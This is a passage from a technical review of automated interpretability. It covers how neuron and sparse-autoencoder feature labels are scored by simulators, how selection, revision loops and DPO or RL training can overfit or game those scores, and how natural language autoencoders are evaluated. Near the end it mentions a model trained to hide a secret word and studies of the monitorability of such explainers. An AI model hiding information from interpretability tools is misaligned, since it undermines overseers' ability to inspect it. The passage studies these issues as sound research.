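A difference of 0.06 may also be too small for a reader to notice. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, the machine's label and the human label both mention technical terms from that field, but the machine's gives three examples and the human's gives seven. The machine's label scored 0.83 and the human's 0.74, yet most readers would take them to mean the same thing.

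Changing the simulator affected the scores far more than changing the author of the labels did. The same machine labels scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other, so scores from studies with different simulators are not comparable. Choi and colleagues point out that their scores are much higher than those OpenAI published in 2023, but the subject model, texts and simulator were all different.

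Some of the gain from fine-tuning a simulator may not come from reading explanations. Chen trained a small scorer on text snippets from Neuronpedia, then trained the same design without explanations. The second version still reached 83% of the first's score on held-out snippets. Neuronpedia's snippets are usually centered on the most active token, which may let a scorer predict activations partly from position. Transluce did not center its texts this way, so the 83% figure does not carry over directly to its simulator. Where such a shortcut exists, it raises the scores of good and bad explanations alike.

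A more serious risk for selection is that the simulator learns meanings for words that people do not share. Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could teach it uninterpretable links between labels and activations, and so raise the scores of labels that people find less clear. For example, if explainers often wrote "technical terms" for neurons that respond to abbreviations, training on those pairs could lead the simulator to predict high activations on abbreviations whenever it reads "technical terms". The label would then score well but mislead people. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting the activations that people predict from labels and training the simulator on those.

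In Transluce's pilot experiments with its interface for inspecting the model, users needed labels precise enough to rule out related texts on which a neuron is inactive, and the team concluded that it needed a score for precision. It also found that some neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated texts.

### Choosing the prompt by its score

A research team also engages in selection when it compares several prompts and keeps the one with the best average score. Averaging over thousands of neurons removes most of the effect of luck, but any consistent bias in the simulator remains.

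Choi and colleagues tested three such choices. Scores were higher when the prompt marked active tokens with braces than when it listed every token with its activation, and higher with one worked example than with several. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the explainer to write out its reasoning before answering, lowered the scores. The team suspected that reasoning steps and extra examples made the candidates less varied, but extra examples lowered the score even when there was only one candidate and variety could not help.

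The simulator was trained on labels written with the brace format, so the team repeated the brace-format comparison with the prompted simulator and got the same result. The team did not report doing the same for chain-of-thought. Labels written after explicit reasoning may be worse, or they may only differ in style from the simulator's training labels. Having people rate the labels could help determine which is true.

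In an earlier study, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) did collect such ratings. They compared OpenAI's original list of tokens and activations with four shorter formats on neurons of GPT-2 XL. "Summary" shows the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. "Highlight" puts brackets around those tokens in the text. "Highlight and summary" does both, and the last format adds the activation values of the most active tokens.

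Five of the authors rated the resulting explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced each one. Each rated one neuron per layer, giving 240 ratings for each combination of format and explainer. The table compares these ratings with average simulation scores, both for neurons whose original explanations had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release.

| Format | Score, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 as explainer | Rating, GPT-4 |
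|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.242 | 3.49 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 0.293 | 4.31 | 0.225 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 0.260 | 4.05 | 0.224 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 0.283 | 4.20 | 0.217 | 4.35 |
| Highlight, summary and values | 0.279 | 3.84 | 0.222 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the prompt formats ranked in the same order by score as by the raters' judgments, except that the middle two were swapped. The highest-scoring prompt produced the explanations the raters liked best, and choosing it would have cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-4, the formats were too close to separate by rating or, overall, by score.

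The original format's small lead in the GPT-4 scores is partly due to selection. Lee and colleagues point out that these neurons were sampled because GPT-4 had already explained them well with that format. On randomly chosen neurons, the original format scored 0.121 and the summary format 0.124.

The study also used 19 artificial neurons that OpenAI had designed with known correct explanations. With both explainers, the summary format produced explanations closer in meaning to the correct ones, but the result was borderline statistically significant because there were so few neurons.

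This is direct evidence that selecting by score can agree with human judgment, though the optimization was mild. The researchers compared only five formats, and their simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, had not been fine-tuned on candidate explanations. The raters had also co-written the paper, and they judged each explanation against the neuron's strongest activations, so they could have missed some of the same errors as the simulator. How well the agreement would hold with 25 candidates per neuron and a simulator trained on earlier winning explanations remains untested.

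### What later work has added

The closest thing to an outside test of Transluce's labels came in January 2025, when Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared them with simpler labels on 2,560 neurons of the same model (*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*). Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had played no part in selecting the labels, read each one and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A label passed if the first five sentences had a higher average activation than the other five, using the most active token in each sentence.

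Transluce's labels passed for 89.8% of neurons. Labels that the researchers generated with GPT-4o-mini from Transluce's activation data, without selecting them by score, passed for 85.6%, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. At least by this measure, optimizing against the simulator did not make the labels worse. The comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, because Transluce's labels also came from a distilled explainer. The test is also lenient, since a label passes however small the difference in activation. Like other generation scores, it does not detect when a label is too narrow.

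Gur-Arieh and colleagues also amplified individual neurons and asked a language model to match each label to the text the subject model then produced. Labels written from the words a neuron promotes did better on this test than Transluce's labels. Transluce had selected its labels for how well they predicted activations, which didn't directly reward describing a neuron's effects.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on the Transluce study, trained a simulator in the same way on labels from Neuronpedia. Explainers trained to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels scored up to 0.456 on new features, compared with 0.433 for Neuronpedia's own labels. Such an explainer may avoid some of the random mistakes in its training labels, or its wording may suit the simulator better. The simulation score can't distinguish between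 these possibilities.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used Transluce's labels to classify neurons active during moral reasoning, and it states that its authors did not verify individual labels on their prompts. For part of the analysis, Transluce's software had GPT-4o-mini shorten each label, then grouped the shortened labels by meaning. The simulation scores used to select the labels applied to the original wording, so the groups were based on text that nobody had scored.

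None of these papers repeats Transluce's comparison of validation and test scores, or its comparison of human and machine labels under two simulators. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't either, although it also uses a fine-tuned Llama simulator to choose among candidates. It shows its explanations beside ones written by Transluce's method only in a table of examples. Its system writes eight candidates at a time, keeps the best and uses the scores of earlier attempts to write the next eight. The reported scores appear to come from the same validation texts that guided this search.

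## Revising an explanation after seeing its failures

Revision gives the explainer some information about why a label scored badly, which best-of-k selection does not. The explainer proposes a label, the system tests it on texts, and the explainer receives the results and writes a new version. This repeats until a label passes or the system reaches its limit on the number of rounds. Depending on the system, the explainer receives new measurements of the feature or only the label's score.

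In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 read an explanation and invent possible counterexamples. They recorded the neuron's activations on these, and GPT-4 then rewrote the explanation to fit the results. For the label "the word *stop*", a useful counterexample would be a sentence about a bus stop. The team had reason to look for such cases because Leo Gao, who found a neuron for "don't stop", had been the first of them to notice that the explanations were too broad.

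OpenAI reported that revising explanations raised their scores, but its summary gives no figure. The gain would depend on the scoring texts, since correctly narrowing an explanation may barely change its score unless they include close negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses similarity to find close negatives that expose overly broad explanations. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar texts, because they only describe a correlation.

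### New test sentences in every round

*SAGE* builds a longer loop around the same idea, for features of sparse autoencoders. GPT-5 plays every role in it. It first reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and writes four explanations, at least one of which should concern what does not activate the feature. Each explanation then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-5 writes a sentence to test the explanation, usually one that should activate the feature if the explanation is right.
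2. The subject model processes the sentence, and the system records the feature's activation.
3. GPT-5 compares the result with the prediction. It accepts the explanation after a strong activation, rejects it after repeated failures, or rewords it after a partial match. If the result contradicts the explanation outright, GPT-5 can also keep the wording and try another sentence.

The loop stops when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation, or when it reaches a turn limit. GPT-5 then reviews the evidence and may ask for more tests. After at most three reviews, it combines the accepted explanations into a final label.

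Neuronpedia's label for one feature of Qwen3-4B was English negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation on either, and narrowed the label to "can't". For another feature, *SAGE* confirmed activations on locking commands in Python, C++ and Java, then tried a sentence about turning the lock on a door. The feature stayed inactive, and the final label excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

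*SAGE* compares its labels with Neuronpedia's on three subject models, using ten features from each of four layers per model. Averaged over the twelve layers, the generation score was 0.59 for SAGE's labels and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's, and the simulation score was 0.71 and 0.64. The largest relative gain in generation score was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, where it rose from 0.12 to 0.67 and the simulation score rose from 0.52 to 0.68. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, the generation score rose from 0.12 to 0.23 while the simulation score stayed at 0.65.

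The generation score closely resembles the test inside the loop, which also runs the subject model on sentences written from the label. The final sentences are new, but the loop has already favored labels from which GPT-5 can write activating sentences. *SAGE* says only that "an LLM" wrote the final sentences. If it was GPT-5, any quirk in how it reads a label would help that label in both tests.

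The simulation score is better evidence. *SAGE* computed it on held-out texts with high, medium and low activations, separate from both the ten texts the explainer had read and the sentences GPT-5 invented for the revision loop. The gain of 0.07 suggests that the revised labels describe the features better. But feedback may not have caused the improvement, because *SAGE* also makes many more attempts than a single-pass explainer and writes longer labels. Increasing only the number of initial explanations, from 5 to 15, raised the simulation score slightly, from 0.648 to 0.667.

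GPT-5 is allowed to keep an explanation that a test contradicted and change the test sentence instead, which could let bad labels through. Suppose a label is so broad that only 30% of the sentences that fit it activate the feature. If one success in four tries were enough, such a label would pass 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The real rate is probably lower, because GPT-5 is shown the earlier failures and is instructed to use at least two or three tests per explanation.

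Like a generation score, these tests can fail to show that a label is too narrow. The evaluation of MAIA, an earlier agent that revises explanations of image models, partly addressed this problem. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, GPT-4 wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the unit and seven of unrelated images for each of three competing explanations. A separate copy of GPT-4 then read one explanation at a time and chose, from all 42 descriptions, the seven most likely and the seven least likely to activate the unit. This tests each explanation on images that fit its competitors as well as images that fit it.

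MAIA was also tested on artificial units built to have known correct explanations. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an older single-step method and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people. This suggests that testing and revising can improve an explanation's quality as well as its score, at least for units that respond to images.

### When the explainer sees only the score

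Liu and colleagues' *NeuronScope* system gives the explainer much less information. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of a neuron and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". An embedding model groups similar conditions, and the condition closest to each group's center becomes that group's starting label.

GPT-4o then revises the labels for each group separately. It receives the group's earlier labels and their scores, ranked from highest to lowest, with an instruction to refine the best one. It writes eight new candidates, and a fine-tuned Llama simulator scores them. The highest-scoring candidate is added to the list of earlier labels, and the loop runs for up to five rounds. GPT-4o receives no texts or activations at this stage, so its input doesn't show why one label scored better than another.

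Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table gives the average scores over the four layers.

| Subject model | Before revision | After revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.404 | 0.456 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.527 | 0.613 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.474 | 0.573 | 0.10 |

Revision raised the average score in all twelve layers, but this result compares a single initial label with the best of about 40 candidates. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 40 lies on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the candidates' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.05, choosing among 40 independent candidates would produce the whole gain without any feedback. A fair comparison would have GPT-4o write 40 candidates without seeing the history.

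Every round of revision relied on the same simulator and apparently the same validation texts as the final scoring. Some of the gain may therefore come from luck with those texts or from wording that suits this simulator. Liu and colleagues also tracked 20 neurons and found that their scores levelled off after about five rounds. Stopping there is reasonable because more rounds would add little to the score, but the plateau doesn't show whether the labels were still improving.

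In one published example of score-only feedback, a neuron first labeled as activating on incomplete code snippets was relabeled as activating on "standalone, unfinished programming code fragments that lack complete syntax or contextual closure". The new label is more specific because it adds that the fragments stand alone, but GPT-4o had seen no new text that could support this. The addition may be true, or it may just have made the simulator's predictions slightly more accurate on the validation texts.

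### How repeated feedback wears out a set of texts

Suppose one of 25 validation texts happens to be a football report that activates the feature. A label that mentions sport scores slightly higher on this set, so the explainer keeps the word. In the next round, another word raises the score through a different coincidence. After several rounds, the label can fit these 25 texts much better than it fits the feature, even if the explainer has never seen the texts.

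Researchers studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predictions again and again and see their scores on hidden data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the simpler case in which all candidates exist before anyone draws the data. Suppose a label's score is an average over n independent contexts, each worth between 0 and 1, as in detection accuracy. The chance that one label's score differs from its long-run average by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For k labels, the chance that any of them does so is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

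ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

With 25 contexts, 25 labels and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.37. Increasing the number of labels to 1,000 raises ε only to 0.46, while increasing the number of contexts to 100 instead lowers it to 0.19. The formula doesn't strictly apply to simulation scores, because a correlation over pooled tokens isn't an average over contexts, but repeated feedback can make the texts less reliable as a test in the same way.

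The calculation no longer holds under revision because the explainer chooses later labels in response to earlier scores. We then have to count every label it could have written in response to any possible feedback. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, express this in bits. If the feedback so far fits into b bits, it can take at most 2^b forms, so there are at most 2^b possible next labels.

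For example, suppose the score is the share of 25 contexts that the scorer judges correctly, so it has 26 possible values. The table gives ε for δ = 0.05 in three cases: labels fixed in advance, labels revised after learning only whether the last one passed, and labels revised after seeing the full score. Each ε counts every label the explainer could have reached.

| Labels tried | Fixed in advance | Pass or fail after each | Full score after each |
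|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.37 | 0.65 | no guarantee |

For 25 labels with full scores, the formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing about a score between 0 and 1. If the explainer could also read the validation texts its label failed on, the feedback would contain far more bits, and the next label could list those texts as exceptions.

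Blum and Hardt demonstrate this danger with an attack on a simulated competition. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers for 12,000 items, 4,000 of which determine the public score, then keeps the submissions that scored at least as well as chance and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers score well above chance on the 4,000 items but remain at chance on the other 8,000. With k submissions and n scored items, this false improvement grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas the largest error for submissions fixed in advance grows only with √(log k / n).

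Both papers propose ways to reveal less. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Since a score can't exceed 1, it can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so most submissions reveal very little. Thresholdout, the method of Dwork and colleagues, lets an analyst work freely on one set of data and checks each result against a second set. The analyst learns only that the two sets agree or, if they don't, receives a value with random noise added.

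If applied to labels, the Ladder would show the explainer a new score only after a clear improvement, whereas *NeuronScope* passes on its scores even when the differences are small. But neither method guarantees anything useful with only 25 contexts. When fresh text is plentiful, drawing new contexts for the final score is easier.

Actual losses are usually far smaller than these limits. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition, which used 3,600 items for the public ranking and 8,400 for the final one. They found little overfitting. The leading submissions even did slightly worse on the public items than on the final ones, though random variation could explain the difference.

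One reason is that the formula allows for the most variable scores possible. If the scorer judges 90% of contexts correctly, the score over 25 contexts has a standard deviation of 0.06 and will usually fall within about 0.12 of its long-run average, whereas the formula allows a difference of 0.27 for a single label. The formula also treats every label as a separate chance for a large error, while revised versions of one label tend to succeed and fail on the same texts. When Blum and Hardt split the data in different ways, they saw this among the best submissions, whose scores tended to rise and fall together.

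The limits also assume an opponent who uses every bit of feedback to exploit the data, whereas an explainer normally tries to write a plausible description. If it keeps a revision only when the score clearly improves, it behaves much like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that this kind of behavior is one reason why reusing the same data often does little harm. When Transluce selected among labels without revising them, the winners' scores differed by only 0.04 on average between validation and test texts. No comparable figure exists for *SAGE* or *NeuronScope*, whose explainers adapt to feedback, so their gap could be larger.

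### Evidence and scores as feedback

These limits apply only to luck in the choice of contexts, not to the scorer's bias. The kind of feedback matters for both problems.

When *SAGE* tests a feature on "won't" and finds it inactive, that result is a fact about the subject model and remains true whichever scorer is used later. Each round also uses new sentences, so the held-out texts stay unused until the final evaluation. When the explainer's only feedback is a score on a fixed set of texts, that feedback doesn't show whether a higher score came from a better description, a coincidence in the texts or a phrase that the simulator handles well.

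New measurements can still mislead, because the explainer chooses what to measure. GPT-5 tests the exceptions it generates, so it may miss an unexpected second meaning of a feature. It also interprets the results, and may dismiss a failure that should have led it to reject the label. A researcher can reduce the first problem by including texts that GPT-5 did not choose. Some systems, such as *SAEExplainer*, also use activation measurements to train the explainer, so the feedback affects labels for other features too.

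### Changing the feature to fit the explanation

Bills and colleagues also tried the reverse of revision, in which the feature changes to fit its explanation. A weighted combination of neurons, called a direction, may be easier to describe than a single polysemantic neuron. If x_t is the list of neuron activations in a layer at token t, and d is a list of weights, the direction's activation is

a_t = d · x_t

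The search starts from random weights and alternates between two steps. First, the explainer writes an explanation of the current direction, and the simulator predicts the direction's activations. Then the procedure holds those predictions constant and adjusts the weights so that the real activations correlate more strongly with them. Atkinson and Feucht point out that gradient steps can do this because the correlation is a differentiable function of the weights when the predictions are constant.

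In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A score of 0.718 is higher than that of about 98.5% of the neurons explained by the original method. The layer therefore contains directions that are much easier to explain than most of its neurons. This doesn't show that the explainer got better at explaining any neuron, because the procedure could change what was being explained.

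This freedom makes high scores easier to reach. For fixed predictions, ordinary linear regression would find the best direction. If the texts contain fewer tokens than the layer has neurons, some direction can usually match almost any set of predictions perfectly, even those from a meaningless explanation. A score on the texts used to fit the direction would therefore prove little, so a researcher would have to test the direction on other texts.

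Even a direction that scores well on new texts may have little to do with how the subject model works. The search selects for directions that the explainer can describe and the simulator can predict, and a layer may contain information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses a direction, a researcher would have to change the activations along it and measure the effect on the output.

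## Training an explainer model on the score

A trained explainer can write a good label on its first attempt, without sampling or testing candidates. The researcher scores labels for a few thousand features during training, then uses the explainer on all the others. Random variation in the scores mostly cancels out over that many features, as it does when researchers choose a prompt by its average score. But the scorer's bias remains, and the explainer can learn to routinely write labels that fit it.

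### Two training objectives

Reinforcement learning adjusts the explainer's weights to make high-scoring labels more likely. Researchers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let x be what the explainer receives about a feature, y a label, s(x, y) its score, π the explainer in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

E[ s(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

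where the average runs over labels that π writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( s(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each label's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its score, and a smaller β increases the effect of differences in score.

We can apply this formula to Gans's three candidates, where the rare one has the highest score and the lowest quality.

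| Penalty strength β | Chance of the rare candidate | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

With a strong enough penalty, training stops near the best quality. But the score keeps rising as the penalty weight β falls, so researchers need a separate measure of quality to choose β.

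The penalty works best against texts that the starting model would almost never write. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, training can multiply a label's probability by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A label that the starting model writes once in a million attempts could therefore rise to at most about 2%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the same use of the penalty in a related method, where it is meant to prevent descriptions that a scoring model can exploit but people can't understand. The penalty does little against faults that are already common, such as labels that are too broad. If the starting model often writes such labels and the scorer overrates them, the explainer can write more of them with almost no added penalty.

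Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of labels instead. For each feature, the researcher picks a better label y_w and a worse one y_l. Solving the formula for π* for the score and subtracting one label's score from the other's removes Z(x), which leaves only ratios of probabilities. DPO uses these ratios in its loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β log (π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log (π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

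The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the explainer makes the better label more likely relative to the worse one.

The score affects this loss only by deciding which label wins, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. The loss also has no minimum at which training would stop, because if a pair always has the same winner, widening the gap always lowers the loss further, whatever β is. Keeping the explainer near its starting point therefore depends in large part on a low learning rate and a short run. Because the loss depends only on the gap, both labels in a pair can also become less likely while other, unscored labels become more likely.

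### How SAEExplainer builds its pairs

*SAEExplainer*, from June 2026, applies DPO to the features of sparse autoencoders. Its explainers read no activating texts. Each one is the chat version of the subject model, and it receives the feature's vector v, the direction that the feature adds to the subject model's activations. The method adds this vector to the explainer's own activation h at a placeholder token in an early layer, scaled to the same length:

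h′ = h + (‖h‖/‖v‖) · v

The explainer first learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features per layer, which teaches it the format and presumably some of the labels' faults. It then writes six candidate labels for each of another 5,000 or 10,000 features. A second language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the subject model processes them. The candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any token.

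The candidate with the highest score becomes the better label. The worse label is the highest-scoring candidate among those that score at least 15% lower. For example, if the six scores are 60, 54, 40, 12, 0 and 0, the explainer learns to prefer the label that scored 60 over the one that scored 40, because 54 is too close to 60. If no candidate scores at least 15% lower than the better label, the lowest-scoring one becomes the worse label.

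The paper describes the losers as plausible labels whose texts fail to activate the feature, but the rule often picks losers whose texts activate it fairly well. A correct label can lose because another label leads to more extreme texts. Taking the maximum also favors labels that list several guesses, since only one text has to succeed. The procedure never tests texts on which the feature should be inactive.

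Training also excludes a feature if no candidate reaches a minimum activation, or if the best and worst scores differ by less than 10%. The first filter removes the features that the explainer describes worst, so the explainer gets no correction on them.

After the first round of DPO, the improved explainer writes six new candidates per feature, usually for the same features, and a second round trains it on the resulting pairs. The second round uses the first round's explainer as its reference model, so the penalty limits drift within each round, but the total distance from the original model can keep growing. For the smaller subject models, each round took about an hour of training on one GPU and three to four hours of building pairs.

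### What the training gained

The evaluation used 300 new features from each of two layers in three subject models: Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used the generation score from *SAGE*, with ten sentences per label. The input score is the test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran on Transluce's labels, with five matching and five contrasting sentences. For the output score, a language model reads three sets of texts and picks the one that the subject model wrote while the feature was amplified, so guessing would give 33%.

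The table averages the six layers. Neuronpedia's default labels, which the explainer first imitated, come from GPT-4o-mini.

| Source of the labels | Generation score | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| *SAEExplainer* | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

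The trained explainer had the highest generation score in all six layers, and the highest input and output scores in five layers each. It beat labels from much larger models, which it could hardly have done by imitating GPT-4o-mini. It scored 21 points higher than the default labels on the generation score, which closely resembles the reward, and 8 points higher on the output score, which resembles the reward less closely.

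The stage-by-stage results are for layer 15 of the Llama model. Imitation alone scored lowest on all three measures. The first round of DPO raised the input score by 20 points, the output score by 5 points and the generation score by 26%, which apparently means percentage points. The second round improved all three a little further. For one feature, the label was first "references to naval ships and their specifications", then a description of shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and finally a description of the building, commissioning and cancellation of ships, particularly in the Royal Navy. Across these three labels, the share of successful sentences rose from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1.0.

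The first of these labels was clearly poor, but the last one may be too narrow. The feature might respond just as strongly to French ships, and a generation score can't detect that.

The input score has a similar weakness. Under its prompt, the language model must use the label's own words, take them literally and make the five contrasting sentences completely unrelated, so labels that quote trigger words will do well and labels somewhat too broad will rarely fail.

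*SAEExplainer* used different prompts for training and evaluation to keep the two separate. The evaluation texts came from gpt-5.4-mini, but the paper doesn't name the model that wrote the training texts. If the same model wrote both, the explainer may have learned phrases that this model happens to turn into strongly activating sentences, an advantage the Neuronpedia labels would not have had.

### More candidates and a lower output score

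The most direct sign of a Goodhart effect comes from an experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B that drew the pairs from 2, 6 or 10 candidates per feature. Under the normal model, the best of two candidates scores 0.56 standard deviations above the average, the best of six 1.27 and the best of ten 1.54. A larger pool therefore trains the explainer on preferred explanations with more extreme scores.

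| Measure | Change as candidates increase from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Generation score | Rises at each step |
| Input score | Roughly stable |
| Output score | Falls at each step |
| Activation gap between matching and unrelated sentences | Highest at 6 |

The paper plots these results and gives only one value in the text, a gap of 29.94 with six candidates. It attributes them to optimizing for maximum activation, which "inherently imposes a penalty on broad semantic fidelity". According to the paper, a larger pool more often contains a label that mentions specific triggers, and such labels produce higher activations but cover less of the feature's meaning. The paper treats six candidates as the best compromise and uses that number elsewhere.

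This account fits the way the pairs are built. Suppose a feature responds strongly to "don't stop" and more weakly to "won't stop". A label that covers both will usually produce texts of both kinds, while all four texts produced from a label that mentions only "don't stop" can target the strongest case. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include such a narrow label.

The evidence is limited to one layer and three settings, and three values in random order would fall at each step one time in six. In a separate test with four random seeds and 100 features, the output score had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points between seeds, so a small decline could be noise. A larger pool also makes it easier for features to pass the filters, which gives the explainer more training pairs, so the decline may come partly from more training rather than more extreme winners. Either would mean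 stronger optimization of the same reward.

The output score is also an incomplete measure of quality. It tests whether a label describes the feature's effect on the subject model's writing, while the reward concerns what activates the feature, so a label could come to describe the inputs better and the effects worse. None of the four measures shows how many ordinary activating texts the labels still cover, which a researcher would have to check to find out whether the labels had become too narrow.

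### Activations above the recorded maximum

In the two cases that *SAEExplainer* presents in detail, sentences written from the trained explainer's label activated the feature more strongly than any text in Neuronpedia's records. The feature for the programming language Dart reached 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6. A feature for the word "Hates" in film titles reached 12.4, compared with 3.0. The paper presents this as definitive confirmation that the method goes beyond its training labels.

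The activations confirm part of the labels. A sentence written from a false label would rarely activate the feature so strongly, and the sentences written from the Neuronpedia labels shown beside them didn't activate it at all. But going above the maximum adds little evidence. The Dart sentence packs a file name, a core library, "Zone", "async" and "Future" into about 20 words, and the film sentence contains three invented titles with "Hates" in a row. Programmers and film critics rarely write like that. The method rewards labels for extreme activations, so it will tend to find combinations of cues that are rare in ordinary text.

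Neuronpedia's maximum also comes from a limited sample of texts, so an input that exceeds it isn't necessarily strange. For the second feature, the difference is more than fourfold, and running the recorded texts through the same setup would show whether both numbers use the same scale. The film label also leaves open whether "hates" activates the feature outside film titles. Testing one ordinary sentence, such as "She hates Mondays", would be more useful for answering this than finding a higher activation.

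### Do the labels help people?

Two other tests support the method. The first measures how often features with different meanings get similar labels. Among all pairs drawn from 2,000 features, it selects the 10% whose vectors are least alike and calculates what share of them also fall in the 10% whose labels are most alike. If labels were unrelated to vectors, that share would be about 10%. It was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels, probably because so many of them are phrases like "technical terms related to". It was 6.66% for Claude's labels and 3.74% for the trained explainer's.

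Adding random details to the labels could not have produced this result, because it would move the figure toward 10%. The labels do reflect differences between the features. However, the explainer reads the vectors directly, so its labels could vary with the vectors and still describe the features wrongly.

The human test is more convincing. For each of 50 features, three people each read a label and two similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it at all, and chose the text that matched the label. They did not know where the labels came from.

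| Source of the labels | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 31.0 |
| Activation Oracles, an earlier trained explainer | 31.7 |
| GPT | 37.3 |
| Claude | 40.7 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 43.7 |

Guessing would give 25. The lead of almost 13 over the default labels is too large to be chance, but the lead of 3 over Claude's could easily be chance. The inactive text resembles the active text, so labels that are too broad do poorly on this test. The people judging also played no part in the reward. The optimization therefore made the labels more useful in at least one way. But the active text was always a strong example, so a label that covers only the strongest cases would not score any lower, and the experiment with larger pools suggests that the labels have this fault.

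### Training on reconstruction

No published study seems to use reinforcement learning to train a feature explainer on a simulation score, or to track the quality of feature labels as such a score rises. The closest work trains explainers to describe a subject model's entire activation at one token, which mixes many features.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced this method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An explainer turns the activation h into a short text z, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The explainer's reward is based on the squared error, −‖h − ĥ‖², so it is higher when the reconstructed activation is closer to the original. Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude. After this stage, the reconstructions explained about 30 to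 40% of the variance in activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%.

The reward does not require readable text. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising, a form of overoptimization that was obvious from reading the output. With the summaries and a penalty for drift, the texts stayed readable and became more informative on the team's tests. But the share of verifiably false claims stayed roughly flat, even though the score improved greatly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimization would eventually make the texts unreadable again.

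The explainer's starting point also affects the result. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an explainer that began with implausible descriptions. By the end of training, a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for an explainer with the usual start. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that an implausible claim isn't necessarily false, but the reward did little to make the descriptions more plausible. The reconstructor also learns during training, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found in an artificial setting that it can come to rely on false wording.

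In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several measures of quality during training. They trained explainers for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, using four versions of the method with three seeds each. All the measures improved sharply during the first 100 steps, then diverged.

| What the description should reveal | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| The technique behind an immediate answer to a math problem | Declines |
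| The historical period of a piece of prose | Declines |
| The age of a blog's author | Stays flat |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stays flat |
| A secret word that a model has learned to hide | Improves for most of training |
| A concept that the researchers injected into the activation | Improves for most of training |

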